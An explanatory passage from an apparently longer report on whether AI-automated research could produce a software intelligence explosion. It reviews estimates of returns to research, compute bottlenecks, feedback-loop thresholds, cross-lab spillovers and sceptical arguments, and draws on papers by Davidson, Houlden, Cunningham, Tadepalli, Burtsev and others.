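The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which in the long run doubles efficiency another r times. If gains are counted in doublings, r is the gain per cycle, k, in the chain reactions of earlier sections.

Other papers define r differently. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden define r as λ/β multiplied by a fraction that accounts for the compute that research needs. Cunningham and colleagues instead use an elasticity that corresponds to the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.5 when λ = 1 and λ/β = 2.

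### How the doubling times change

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. When λ is 1, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1). The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days, roughly the figure in Eth and Davidson's example.

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| 3rd | 42 | 24 | 15 |
| 4th | 50 | 21 | 11 |
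| 5th | 60 | 19 | 7.5 |
| 10th | 143 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Total for ten doublings | 738 | 188 | 99 |

*Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024.*

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take 275 days in total, and at r = 2 they would take 102 days, but efficiency cannot become infinite. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall below 1 at some point and to reach zero at the physical limits of what software can do with fixed hardware, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

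As with k, the early rounds give only a weak warning. The first three doublings take 108 days at r = 0.8 and 81 days at r = 1.2.

### What the historical record gives

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work, because the equation also applies to human labour. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or 1.5 times a year. If research input had doubled once a year over the same period, r would be 1.5, but it would be only 0.75 if input had doubled every six months.

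The efficiency figure has a 95% range of five to 14 months. If input doubles once a year, that range would put r between 0.9 and 2.4.

The most careful estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the main results.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimated by |
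|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

*The chess range is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the published standard error. The other two are 90% intervals.*

Estimates for other fields are even less certain. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, Ho and Whitfill's 90% range is 0.38 to 2.71, as reported by Chan and colleagues. For linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, Erdil and colleagues found a range of 0.25 to 3.10.

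Only the language-model range lies wholly above 1. Language models are also the closest of these fields to the systems that would do the research, so this result deserves some weight. But computer chess, the field with the best data, has a central estimate below 1. Even there, Erdil and colleagues regard the evidence that research effort drove progress as statistically significant but weak, because they had no way to correct for the possibility that progress also attracted researchers.

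The estimates also depend on the measure of research input. Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who had published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and which researchers first developed for computer vision. The estimate of r is too low if the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the counted one, because the count then exaggerates the growth of research input, and too high if they grew faster.

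The equation's separate exponents look stranger than their ratio. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Chan and colleagues use these averages and a first doubling of 4.5 months to calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 17 months. With the same r, that time rises to 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5, so even a perfect measurement of r would not settle how fast an explosion would be.

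Most estimates measure the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running one. They also miss improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting or tools, and any new abilities that do not show up as efficiency gains. Eth and Davidson think each of these two omissions could double r, which raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the central estimate for computer vision across the threshold or well away from it.

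### Whether labour can replace experiments

The reduction for fixed hardware is the most disputed step. AI researchers need compute to run experiments, and compute grew rapidly over the years the data covers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from their larger computers. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which improves performance greatly at large scale but only slightly at small scale. Researchers with small computers would have had little reason to adopt it.

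A common way to include compute is to replace L in the Jones equation with

L^α × C^(1−α)

where C is the compute available for experiments and α (alpha) is the share of research output that depends on labour. If C stays fixed while the AI workforce grows, r falls to α times its former value. Ho and Whitfill estimated from the way AI companies divide their research spending that compute accounts for about two thirds, which leaves an α of one third. Their estimate for computer vision then drops from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Both are below 1.

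Budget shares are a reasonable guide to α if companies spend where it brings the most progress, but interviews with researchers suggest a much smaller role for compute. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow their progress by only 40%. In the formula above, this implies a compute share of about 0.22, because 10^−0.22 is 0.6. The estimate would then fall only to 1.47 for language models and to 0.98 for vision. Language-model research is therefore above the threshold if the compute share is estimated from the interviews, but below it if the share is estimated from budgets.

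The interviews are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the researchers were guessing about a situation they had not been in. The budget method is also limited, because companies racing to expand may split their spending in a way that is far from optimal.

The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If it cannot, progress would stall however large r was. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a production function, an equation for how much research a given mix of labour and compute produces. With the first, they found that labour could readily replace compute. The second allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow with the largest models to remain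 useful, and with it they found that the two inputs could hardly replace each other.

The second result would rule out a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues explain that more efficient software would not help, because it would reduce the compute needed for the largest models and for the experiments in the same proportion. If developers used the freed compute to train still larger models, the experiments would have to grow as well. Data from four companies are not enough to establish whether experiments really need to keep pace with the largest models.

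Between these extremes, labour could replace compute up to a point. Economists describe this with a function that sets a ceiling:

research input = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with L and C both set to 1 today, and a as the weight on labour. When ρ (rho) is negative, an unlimited supply of labour makes the first term vanish, and research input can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times its present level. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reply to the compute objection, puts the resulting limit on the speed of progress at about 30 times today's when ρ is −0.2. That figure is correct if labour and compute have equal weight, since 0.5^(−5) is 32. But it is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising compute's weight to two thirds lowers the ceiling to 7.6, and keeping equal weights but changing ρ to −0.5 lowers it to 4.

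A ceiling of this kind would eventually end the acceleration, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research input stopped growing. Before then, progress could still run many times faster than today. Epoch AI has argued that how long the acceleration lasts depends on how strongly insight and experiments rely on each other, and that no good estimate exists.

Eth and Davidson give several replies to the objection. Efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed stock of hardware could run more experiments. AI researchers could choose experiments better, catch mistakes before running them, and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They could also work on methods that need little compute, such as prompting. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4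 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

The GPT-4 case is evidence, but only about how a known design performs as it grows. To escape the compute limit, AI researchers would also have to use small-scale tests to identify new designs that work best at large scale, and the transformer shows why this can be hard. A developer could help measure the compute limit by giving comparable research teams different compute budgets and seeing how much each team improved the software.

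### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden then asked how large and how fast a software intelligence explosion would be. In their scenario, a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays constant from then on. They ran many simulations, drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a range.

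The first quantity is the immediate speed-up when AI takes over. They assume that software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times faster than its pace in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They base this partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When the researchers directly estimated how much faster AI progress as a whole would become, their average answer was 5 times. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the average was 14. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of very high answers. The two averages differ by a factor of almost three, even though they come from the same five people, which suggests that the survey supports only a rough estimate.

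The second quantity is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This value already allows for compute, and they raised it because AI systems would become more capable as well as more numerous. They conclude that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump. That percentage follows directly from the range they chose. They sample r uniformly on a log scale, so it is above 1 in 58% of the simulations. If both ends of the range were a quarter lower, the figure would be 45%.

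The third is the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ after full automation. They reason that the first fully automated system might need 10²⁸ calculations to train, and that human learning is about 10,000 times more efficient. Better data and algorithms could bring improvements beyond human learning, but they say this part of the estimate is largely a guess. Effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the distance is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

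In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or one to three years' worth of progress. An explosion that starts just above the threshold is therefore fairly short in this model, even if the limit is far away. If r instead held steady until close to the limit, the same starting values would produce a much larger explosion.

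| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

*Forecast by Davidson and Houlden, with compute held constant.*

For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. A "year of progress" here includes gains from growing compute, which Davidson and Houlden take to be half the total. To achieve three years of progress in one year without more compute, software would have to improve, on average, six times as fast as it has recently.

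This makes the initial speed-up important. At the median speed-up of 8, software that kept its new pace for a year would deliver four years of total progress without accelerating further. The 60% chance in the table's first row is therefore not mainly evidence of an explosion, meaning r above 1. The ten-year result does need further acceleration in most cases, because software must average 20 times its recent pace.

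Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its specific numbers. A commenter on LessWrong feared that the formal presentation would lead readers to think the estimates constrain the answer. That criticism is fair for the percentages. The simulations are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, which would be hard to see without a model. Toby Ord also criticises the model for treating progress as continuous when each round of research takes time.

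### A large speed-up below the threshold

If the initial jump can account for so much of the growth, a finding that r is below 1 is less reassuring than it sounds. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together they take 300 days and multiply capacity by 32, which matches Eth and Davidson's conclusion that AI capacity would grow about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

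Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. If full automation made this pace eight times faster, r were 0.7 and λ were 1, the pace would fall back to its old level after seven doublings, which would take less than eight months instead of 21. Over the first year, software would double 8.4 times instead of four, which is about two years of software progress in one. If compute were frozen, overall AI progress that year would be close to its normal speed, because the extra software progress would roughly make up for the missing compute growth.

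Diminishing returns to parallel work slow this decline, because slower workforce growth then reduces progress by less. If they reduced the effective exponent on labour from 1 to 0.5, with the same initial jump and the same r, software would double about 12 times in the first year. That is three years of software progress, or one and a half years of AI progress overall.

The size of the initial jump depends on how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that AI systems produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computation than today's. Eth and Davidson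 warn that the first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. The jump would then happen gradually as the systems became more efficient.

All these calculations assume that compute stays fixed from the moment of automation, but companies would probably keep building data centres. The feedback would then keep multiplying the gains from new hardware, even with r below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 after allowing for compute. As long as hardware kept growing, software would eventually grow at 3.3 times the rate that the new hardware could sustain by itself, by the formula for a subcritical process, 1/(1 − k). At r = 0.9, the multiple would be 10.

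## Testing for self-sustaining feedback with current data

Estimates of r describe a laboratory in which AI does all the research. At present, people and AI systems share the work, and the division changes every few months. Three papers from 2026 examine when feedback in this shared work becomes self-sustaining, so that progress keeps accelerating even if staff and hardware stop growing. One estimates that the feedback has a little over half the necessary strength, and another estimates that it is close to the threshold. The third explains why the data might not show that the threshold has been crossed.

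### Multiplying and adding the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a network of quantities joined by arrows, each with an elasticity. They calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Where several loops lead back to the same quantity, they add the results.

Their basic model has two loops. In one, algorithmic efficiency directly affects how fast it improves, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models speed up the search for further efficiency gains.

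As an invented example, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability makes improvement 0.3% faster. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the direct effect adds 0.2, the total is 0.8. This is below 1, the level above which acceleration sustains itself, so the growth rate falls over time unless staff or compute grow.

These elasticities are hard to measure, so the paper rearranges the condition into three parts that match available data more closely:

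returns to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The returns to research are r from the previous section, except that research input now includes compute as well as people. The rearrangement assumes that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments all contribute to a single quantity, research effort. Under that assumption, data on past research, done mostly by humans, can help predict what AI research would achieve.

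### Where 15% and 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year. Staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled every year, so the returns to research are 1.

The effect of efficiency on capability is estimated from the relation between models' training compute and their ECI scores. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 ECI points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The estimate assumes that a gain in efficiency raises a model's score as much as an equal gain in compute.

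They found almost no evidence for the remaining number, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. The other two numbers multiply to 6.5, so this one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic would be past the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

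To compare this threshold with experience, they look at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI sped up engineering at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview put their speed-up at about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase comes to

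ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point.

These numbers also give a gain per cycle, k. One extra ECI point raises research effort by about 9%. That eventually raises efficiency by about 9%, which adds 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56 points. With k at 0.56, a one-point improvement would grow to about 2.3 points before the feedback died out.

The result is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the paper's survey of the evidence includes other values for several inputs, and some of these change it substantially.

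| Assumption | Threshold per ECI point | Estimate per ECI point | Gain per cycle (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold speed-up applies only to labour, a third of research input | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

*The first row follows Cunningham and colleagues. Each of the others changes one input to a value from their review of earlier work.*

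The tenfold figure is one published estimate for the whole process of building a model, including the stages after the main training run. If it is right and nothing else changes, the loop is already past the threshold. The last two rows suggest otherwise and have better support. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold speed-up very likely an overestimate, and they warn that people's speed on their own tasks rises by more than research output does, since labour is only one of the inputs. A survey of technical workers by METR found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

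Other weaknesses do not fit easily in a table. The staff reported on Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8, a different model. Efficiency may also improve capability less than compute does, because some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the returns to research are below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. The authors left this out because they think the share is still small.

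They still expect the 9% to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and there is no reason for the effect of one point to stay the same as models do more of the work. The 9% is an average over 16 points, which can hide such a rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each of those would have been worth 15%, exactly the threshold. So even if every input is correct, the loop could be at the threshold today despite the 9% average.

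### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop requires models to improve only at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help with that search, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Their condition for efficiency to accelerate includes only the narrow ones. Models could keep getting better at optimising code and training methods, where a computer can check the result quickly, while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to verify or has little training data.

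The distinction affects what a test can detect. An analyst who tracked only economic output or a benchmark of general office work could miss an acceleration inside AI research, and that acceleration might never have much effect outside the field. The authors think a narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term, but that it could spread, for example if a system built to improve benchmark scores discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

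The same reasoning applies within AI research. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that part a thousand times more efficient, the other would still use as much compute as before, so total efficiency would only about double. The paper calls such an episode a growth spurt. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold during the spurt, then stop holding as the unimproved part comes to account for most of the compute. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

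The calibration also leaves out economic loops, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which in turn produce better models. In the paper's extended condition, these loops add to the core loop. If the core loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops would need to contribute only another 0.44 for the whole system to accelerate by itself. According to the paper, the larger economic loops should be slower, and calculating the total would require estimates of five more elasticities. A result below 1 for the software loop is therefore no evidence that an AI company as a whole is below the threshold.

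### The data that developers could publish

Much of the uncertainty comes from outsiders not having numbers that AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they think companies could measure and share.

Measuring the growth of algorithmic efficiency requires knowing how much compute went into each model trained since 2024. For the growth of research input, the information needed is how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models for research. This split is partly known, since Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. No public data was found on how much companies spend on running AI models for research.

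The share of the research budget spent on AI researchers would be especially useful because it gives another way to estimate the missing link from capability to research effort. Older work on the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer implies that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If companies spend their money where it brings the most progress, multiplying that percentage by the share gives the effect of one point on research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, the share would have to be about half the budget if a point is worth 30% more AI researchers, and more than the entire budget if it is worth 15%. These numbers are rough because the trade-off estimates date from 2023 and combine two separate studies. But a company could report the share every quarter without revealing anything about its methods.

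A randomised trial would be more direct. Most studies of AI and productivity compare people who use AI with people who do not, but the formula requires the difference between one model and the next. A company could give some of its researchers the new model and leave others with the old one for a few weeks. The paper also calls for evidence on how well AI systems do on real training problems, as opposed to benchmark questions.

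One proposal for measuring the compute limit is for companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute, though its proponents accept that this is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would be guesses, like those of the researchers interviewed about compute limits, but managers allocate these resources as part of their job.

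### Two conditions that must both hold

A single capability score treats doing new tasks and doing familiar tasks more cheaply as the same kind of improvement. Tadepalli objects to this feature of the standard models. Taken literally, these models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

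His own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do. Efficiency here includes doing the same task to a higher standard, which is not how most people use the word.

Suppose that efficiency improves quickly while the share of tasks stays put. AI labour becomes almost free on the automated tasks, but people still have to do the rest, and research can go no faster than they allow. The most research that a fixed human staff could then produce, compared with what it produces alone, is

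1 / (1 − share)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. At σ = 0 it cannot help at all. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output about sixfold. On 90% of the tasks the limit is about 370-fold. Those are large increases, but each is a ceiling, and since ideas keep getting harder to find, growth slows once research reaches it. Only a rising share of tasks can lift the ceiling.

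Now suppose that the share of research tasks AI can do rises quickly while efficiency stays the same. A company employs 1,000 researchers, and its compute can do the work of another 1,000. As AI learns more tasks, the company can use its compute in more places, but the amount of compute stays the same, so total research never exceeds the work of 2,000 people. If each discovery is harder than the last, a fixed workforce cannot keep growth constant, let alone speed it up.

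The slower kind of progress therefore sets the pace in the long run, and an explosion requires returns above 1 for both.

### How the two returns come out

The efficiency returns are the same r, applied to the cost of running models. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86 a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07. (These are continuous growth rates, so a quantity growing at 0.69 doubles every year.)

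Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability by inferring the automated share from METR's time horizons. He sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He then fits a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

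The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more compute, which the model holds fixed. With 1.31 for the slope of the curve, the capability returns are

(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

where 0.39 is 1 − σ.

Both conditions hold at the central values, the second one easily. But the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn from the ranges he considered plausible. In 95% of the draws, the efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability returns, which varied much more, fell between 0.60 and 8.22.

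| Result of the simulation | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

He warns that 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. He adds that such noisy, historical data could not support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right. Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of acceleration similarly came from a chosen range.

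He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Efficiency progress is also the main source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning its true rate would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

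This input is so uncertain because the estimate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different rates. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17, based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test. Two rates based on training compute are 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for computer vision. The fourth rate, 0.09, counts only the improvements that help at every scale of training. If that rate were dropped and its weight shared between the other two training estimates, the efficiency returns would be 1.24 instead of 1.07. If it were the right one, they would be about 0.1. The central estimate's position just above the threshold therefore depends a good deal on the choice of weights.

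The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. Of the test tasks with measured human times, only 15 took longer than four hours and none took longer than 18.5 hours, so the curve has to be extrapolated to research projects that take weeks or months. Starting the fit at one hour would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. There is also no estimate of σ for AI research. Setting σ = 0 alone would also lower the returns to about 1.4, and making both changes would lower them to about 0.5.

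The model also omits the compute needed for experiments, so an explosion could be less likely than the simulations suggest. It could also be more likely, because the model excludes the possibility that AI takes over every task and doesn't separately account for AI systems that choose research directions better than any person could.

Tadepalli concludes from the two conditions that a cap holding the efficiency returns at or below 1 would rule out an explosion in his model, however fast capabilities grew. At his central estimate, the cap would lower these returns by only about 6%. The bound holds under the model's assumptions, but to apply it a regulator would have to measure efficiency progress to within a few per cent, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than ten.

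His result does not contradict the lower figure from Cunningham and colleagues, because the two calculations cover different periods and a loop that is well below the threshold now can be on course to exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strongly each gain in capability has recently fed back into research, while people still did most of the work. He calculated where the process would end up if efficiency and the share of tasks both kept growing as they have.

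### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will spread by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research. It depends on how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, how much of that benefit survives testing, training and release to reach the next system, and how quickly further progress gets harder:

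reproduction number = (gain in productivity × share that survives) / rate of hardening

As with k, the critical value is 1.

In the simplest case this number is r. With full automation on fixed hardware, the Jones equation gave a growth rate of c × A^(λ−β). If x is the natural logarithm of software efficiency, A, this becomes

growth rate = c × e^(λx) × e^(−βx)

The factor with λ represents the feedback, since a small increase in x raises research productivity λ times as much, and the factor with β represents the hardening. If every gain reaches the next system without delay, the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r. If only 60% of the gain gets through, an r of 1.5 becomes a reproduction number of 0.9. Estimates of r that assume full automation can therefore be too high for a company whose testing or approvals let through only part of what its AI systems produce. Cunningham and colleagues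 calculate a product of the same form, the strength of the loop divided by the rate of hardening.

The number is a poor measure of how fast progress is at a given moment. More money or staff can speed up research without changing the number, so a fast-moving field may be below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to a second, far more advanced level of AI from 96 years to 74. He chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so the dates are not forecasts.

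It is more worrying that feedback could become self-sustaining without a detectable acceleration. Suppose that efficiency triples every year, that β is 1, and that an improvement takes six months to come back as faster research. If the reproduction number is 1.1, Burtsev's formula implies that the pace of progress rises by about 7% in a year. Efficiency would then be growing 3.2-fold a year instead of threefold. Published estimates of that growth range from less than twofold to tenfold, so the difference would be undetectable. The pace would take about ten years to double if the reproduction number stayed at 1.1. If the reproduction number kept rising, the process would already be well past the threshold when the first clear sign of acceleration appeared.

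The number could instead fall back below 1 if the rate of hardening rises as researchers use up the opportunities within one approach to AI, and stay there until another approach opens up new ones. In another illustrative scenario, the number is only slightly above 1 for a limited period, but this still brings human-level AI forward from 24 years away to 13.

Burtsev recommends measuring the strength of the feedback and the rate of hardening over successive development cycles, rather than relying on the slope of a benchmark. These measurements would be the nearest equivalent to Fermi's neutron counts. He notes that existing data do not identify either quantity separately.

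### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

AI companies learn from one another through publications, shared software, staff who change employers and access to each other's products. An improvement at one company can therefore raise research productivity at another. Burtsev shows that, because of these spillovers, a group of companies can exceed the threshold for self-sustaining feedback even when each company alone is below it.

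Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units in that laboratory's next round and 0.4 units in the other's. Alone, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7, and its gains would die out. Together, if both start with one unit, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, then 1.21, and so on. Similarly, two uranium piles that are each too small to sustain a reaction can sustain one together if they are close enough for neutrons escaping from one to enter the other.

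With more laboratories of unequal strength, the calculation uses a table with an entry for each pair. The critical quantity is the table's spectral radius, which is the largest factor by which repeated rounds can multiply improvements across the whole group. In Burtsev's example of global competition, this factor is below 1 for every bloc on its own but about 1.15 for the network as a whole.

A developer could prove that its own feedback loop is not self-sustaining without showing the same for the industry as a whole. To show that, it would also need to know how much its rivals gain from its work and how much it gains from theirs, and other companies hold much of that information. Even good internal measurements could therefore miss the point at which feedback across the industry becomes self-sustaining.

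### The case that the loop is too weak

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, thinks friction will prevent runaway feedback. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research and expects large gains in 2026, but he expects the long-run trend to look more linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that AI does best on narrow problems with a single score, such as reducing a model's error on a test set. Leading researchers have to improve many things at once. One researcher says that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is gaining the last few per cent of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. During his doctorate, enthusiasts promised that automated methods would take over the design of machine-learning systems, but those methods never changed his job.

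He also doubts that thousands of AI agents working in parallel would help much. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think up 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. He cites Amdahl's law from computer design. If 90% of a job can be split up among parallel workers, even an unlimited number of them can make it at most ten times faster, because the last 10% takes as long as before. Finally, people will still decide who gets the computers, although he considers this a smaller obstacle.

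Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to spending on human experts declined much less. The published curve comes from a single run on one problem, so it shows that this pattern can occur but not how general it is.

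Amdahl's law, however, is a weaker objection to an explosion than it appears, because it is Tadepalli's ceiling with σ set to zero, and that ceiling rises whenever AI learns to do more of the job. Lambert's argument requires growth in the automated share to become too slow to sustain an explosion. The steady growth of time horizons is evidence against such a slowdown, but METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR says they differ systematically from real work. They would therefore miss the kind of difficulty Lambert describes. The time-horizon data cannot settle whether models are improving at open-ended research.

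In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. That corresponds to a gain per cycle of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 implied by the published calibration. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a gain that low would mean that AI had raised research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025. If the fourfold speed-up reported at Anthropic applied only to labour, and labour were a third of research input, the factor would be 1.6. Naam's range is therefore consistent with a cautious reading of the same evidence. He still expects very rapid progress, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

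Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* includes the claim that AI progress shows no sign yet of speeding up. It also describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Against their conclusion, it quotes a METR report on Anthropic, based on data the company has not made public. According to the report, progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in training compute, and perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

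Even if that guess is right, the loop may still be below the threshold. AI can speed up research because each new model contributes more than the last, even if each gain leads to a smaller one. This acceleration would end if compute and staff stopped growing. But the report weakens the claim that nothing has changed, at least at one company, and is consistent with the expectation that one more ECI point is worth more than it used to be.

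Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the September paper, have since written a note about it for METR, where they both work. The note gives their own views, not necessarily METR's. They call their calibration very loose and a first draft. They list bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration, including data, compute and skills that help only with AI research, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Although their paper put the loop below its threshold, they conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". To rule it out, they would need a limit that AI researchers could not get around, and one candidate is the time each development cycle takes.

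## What the length of the feedback cycle rules out

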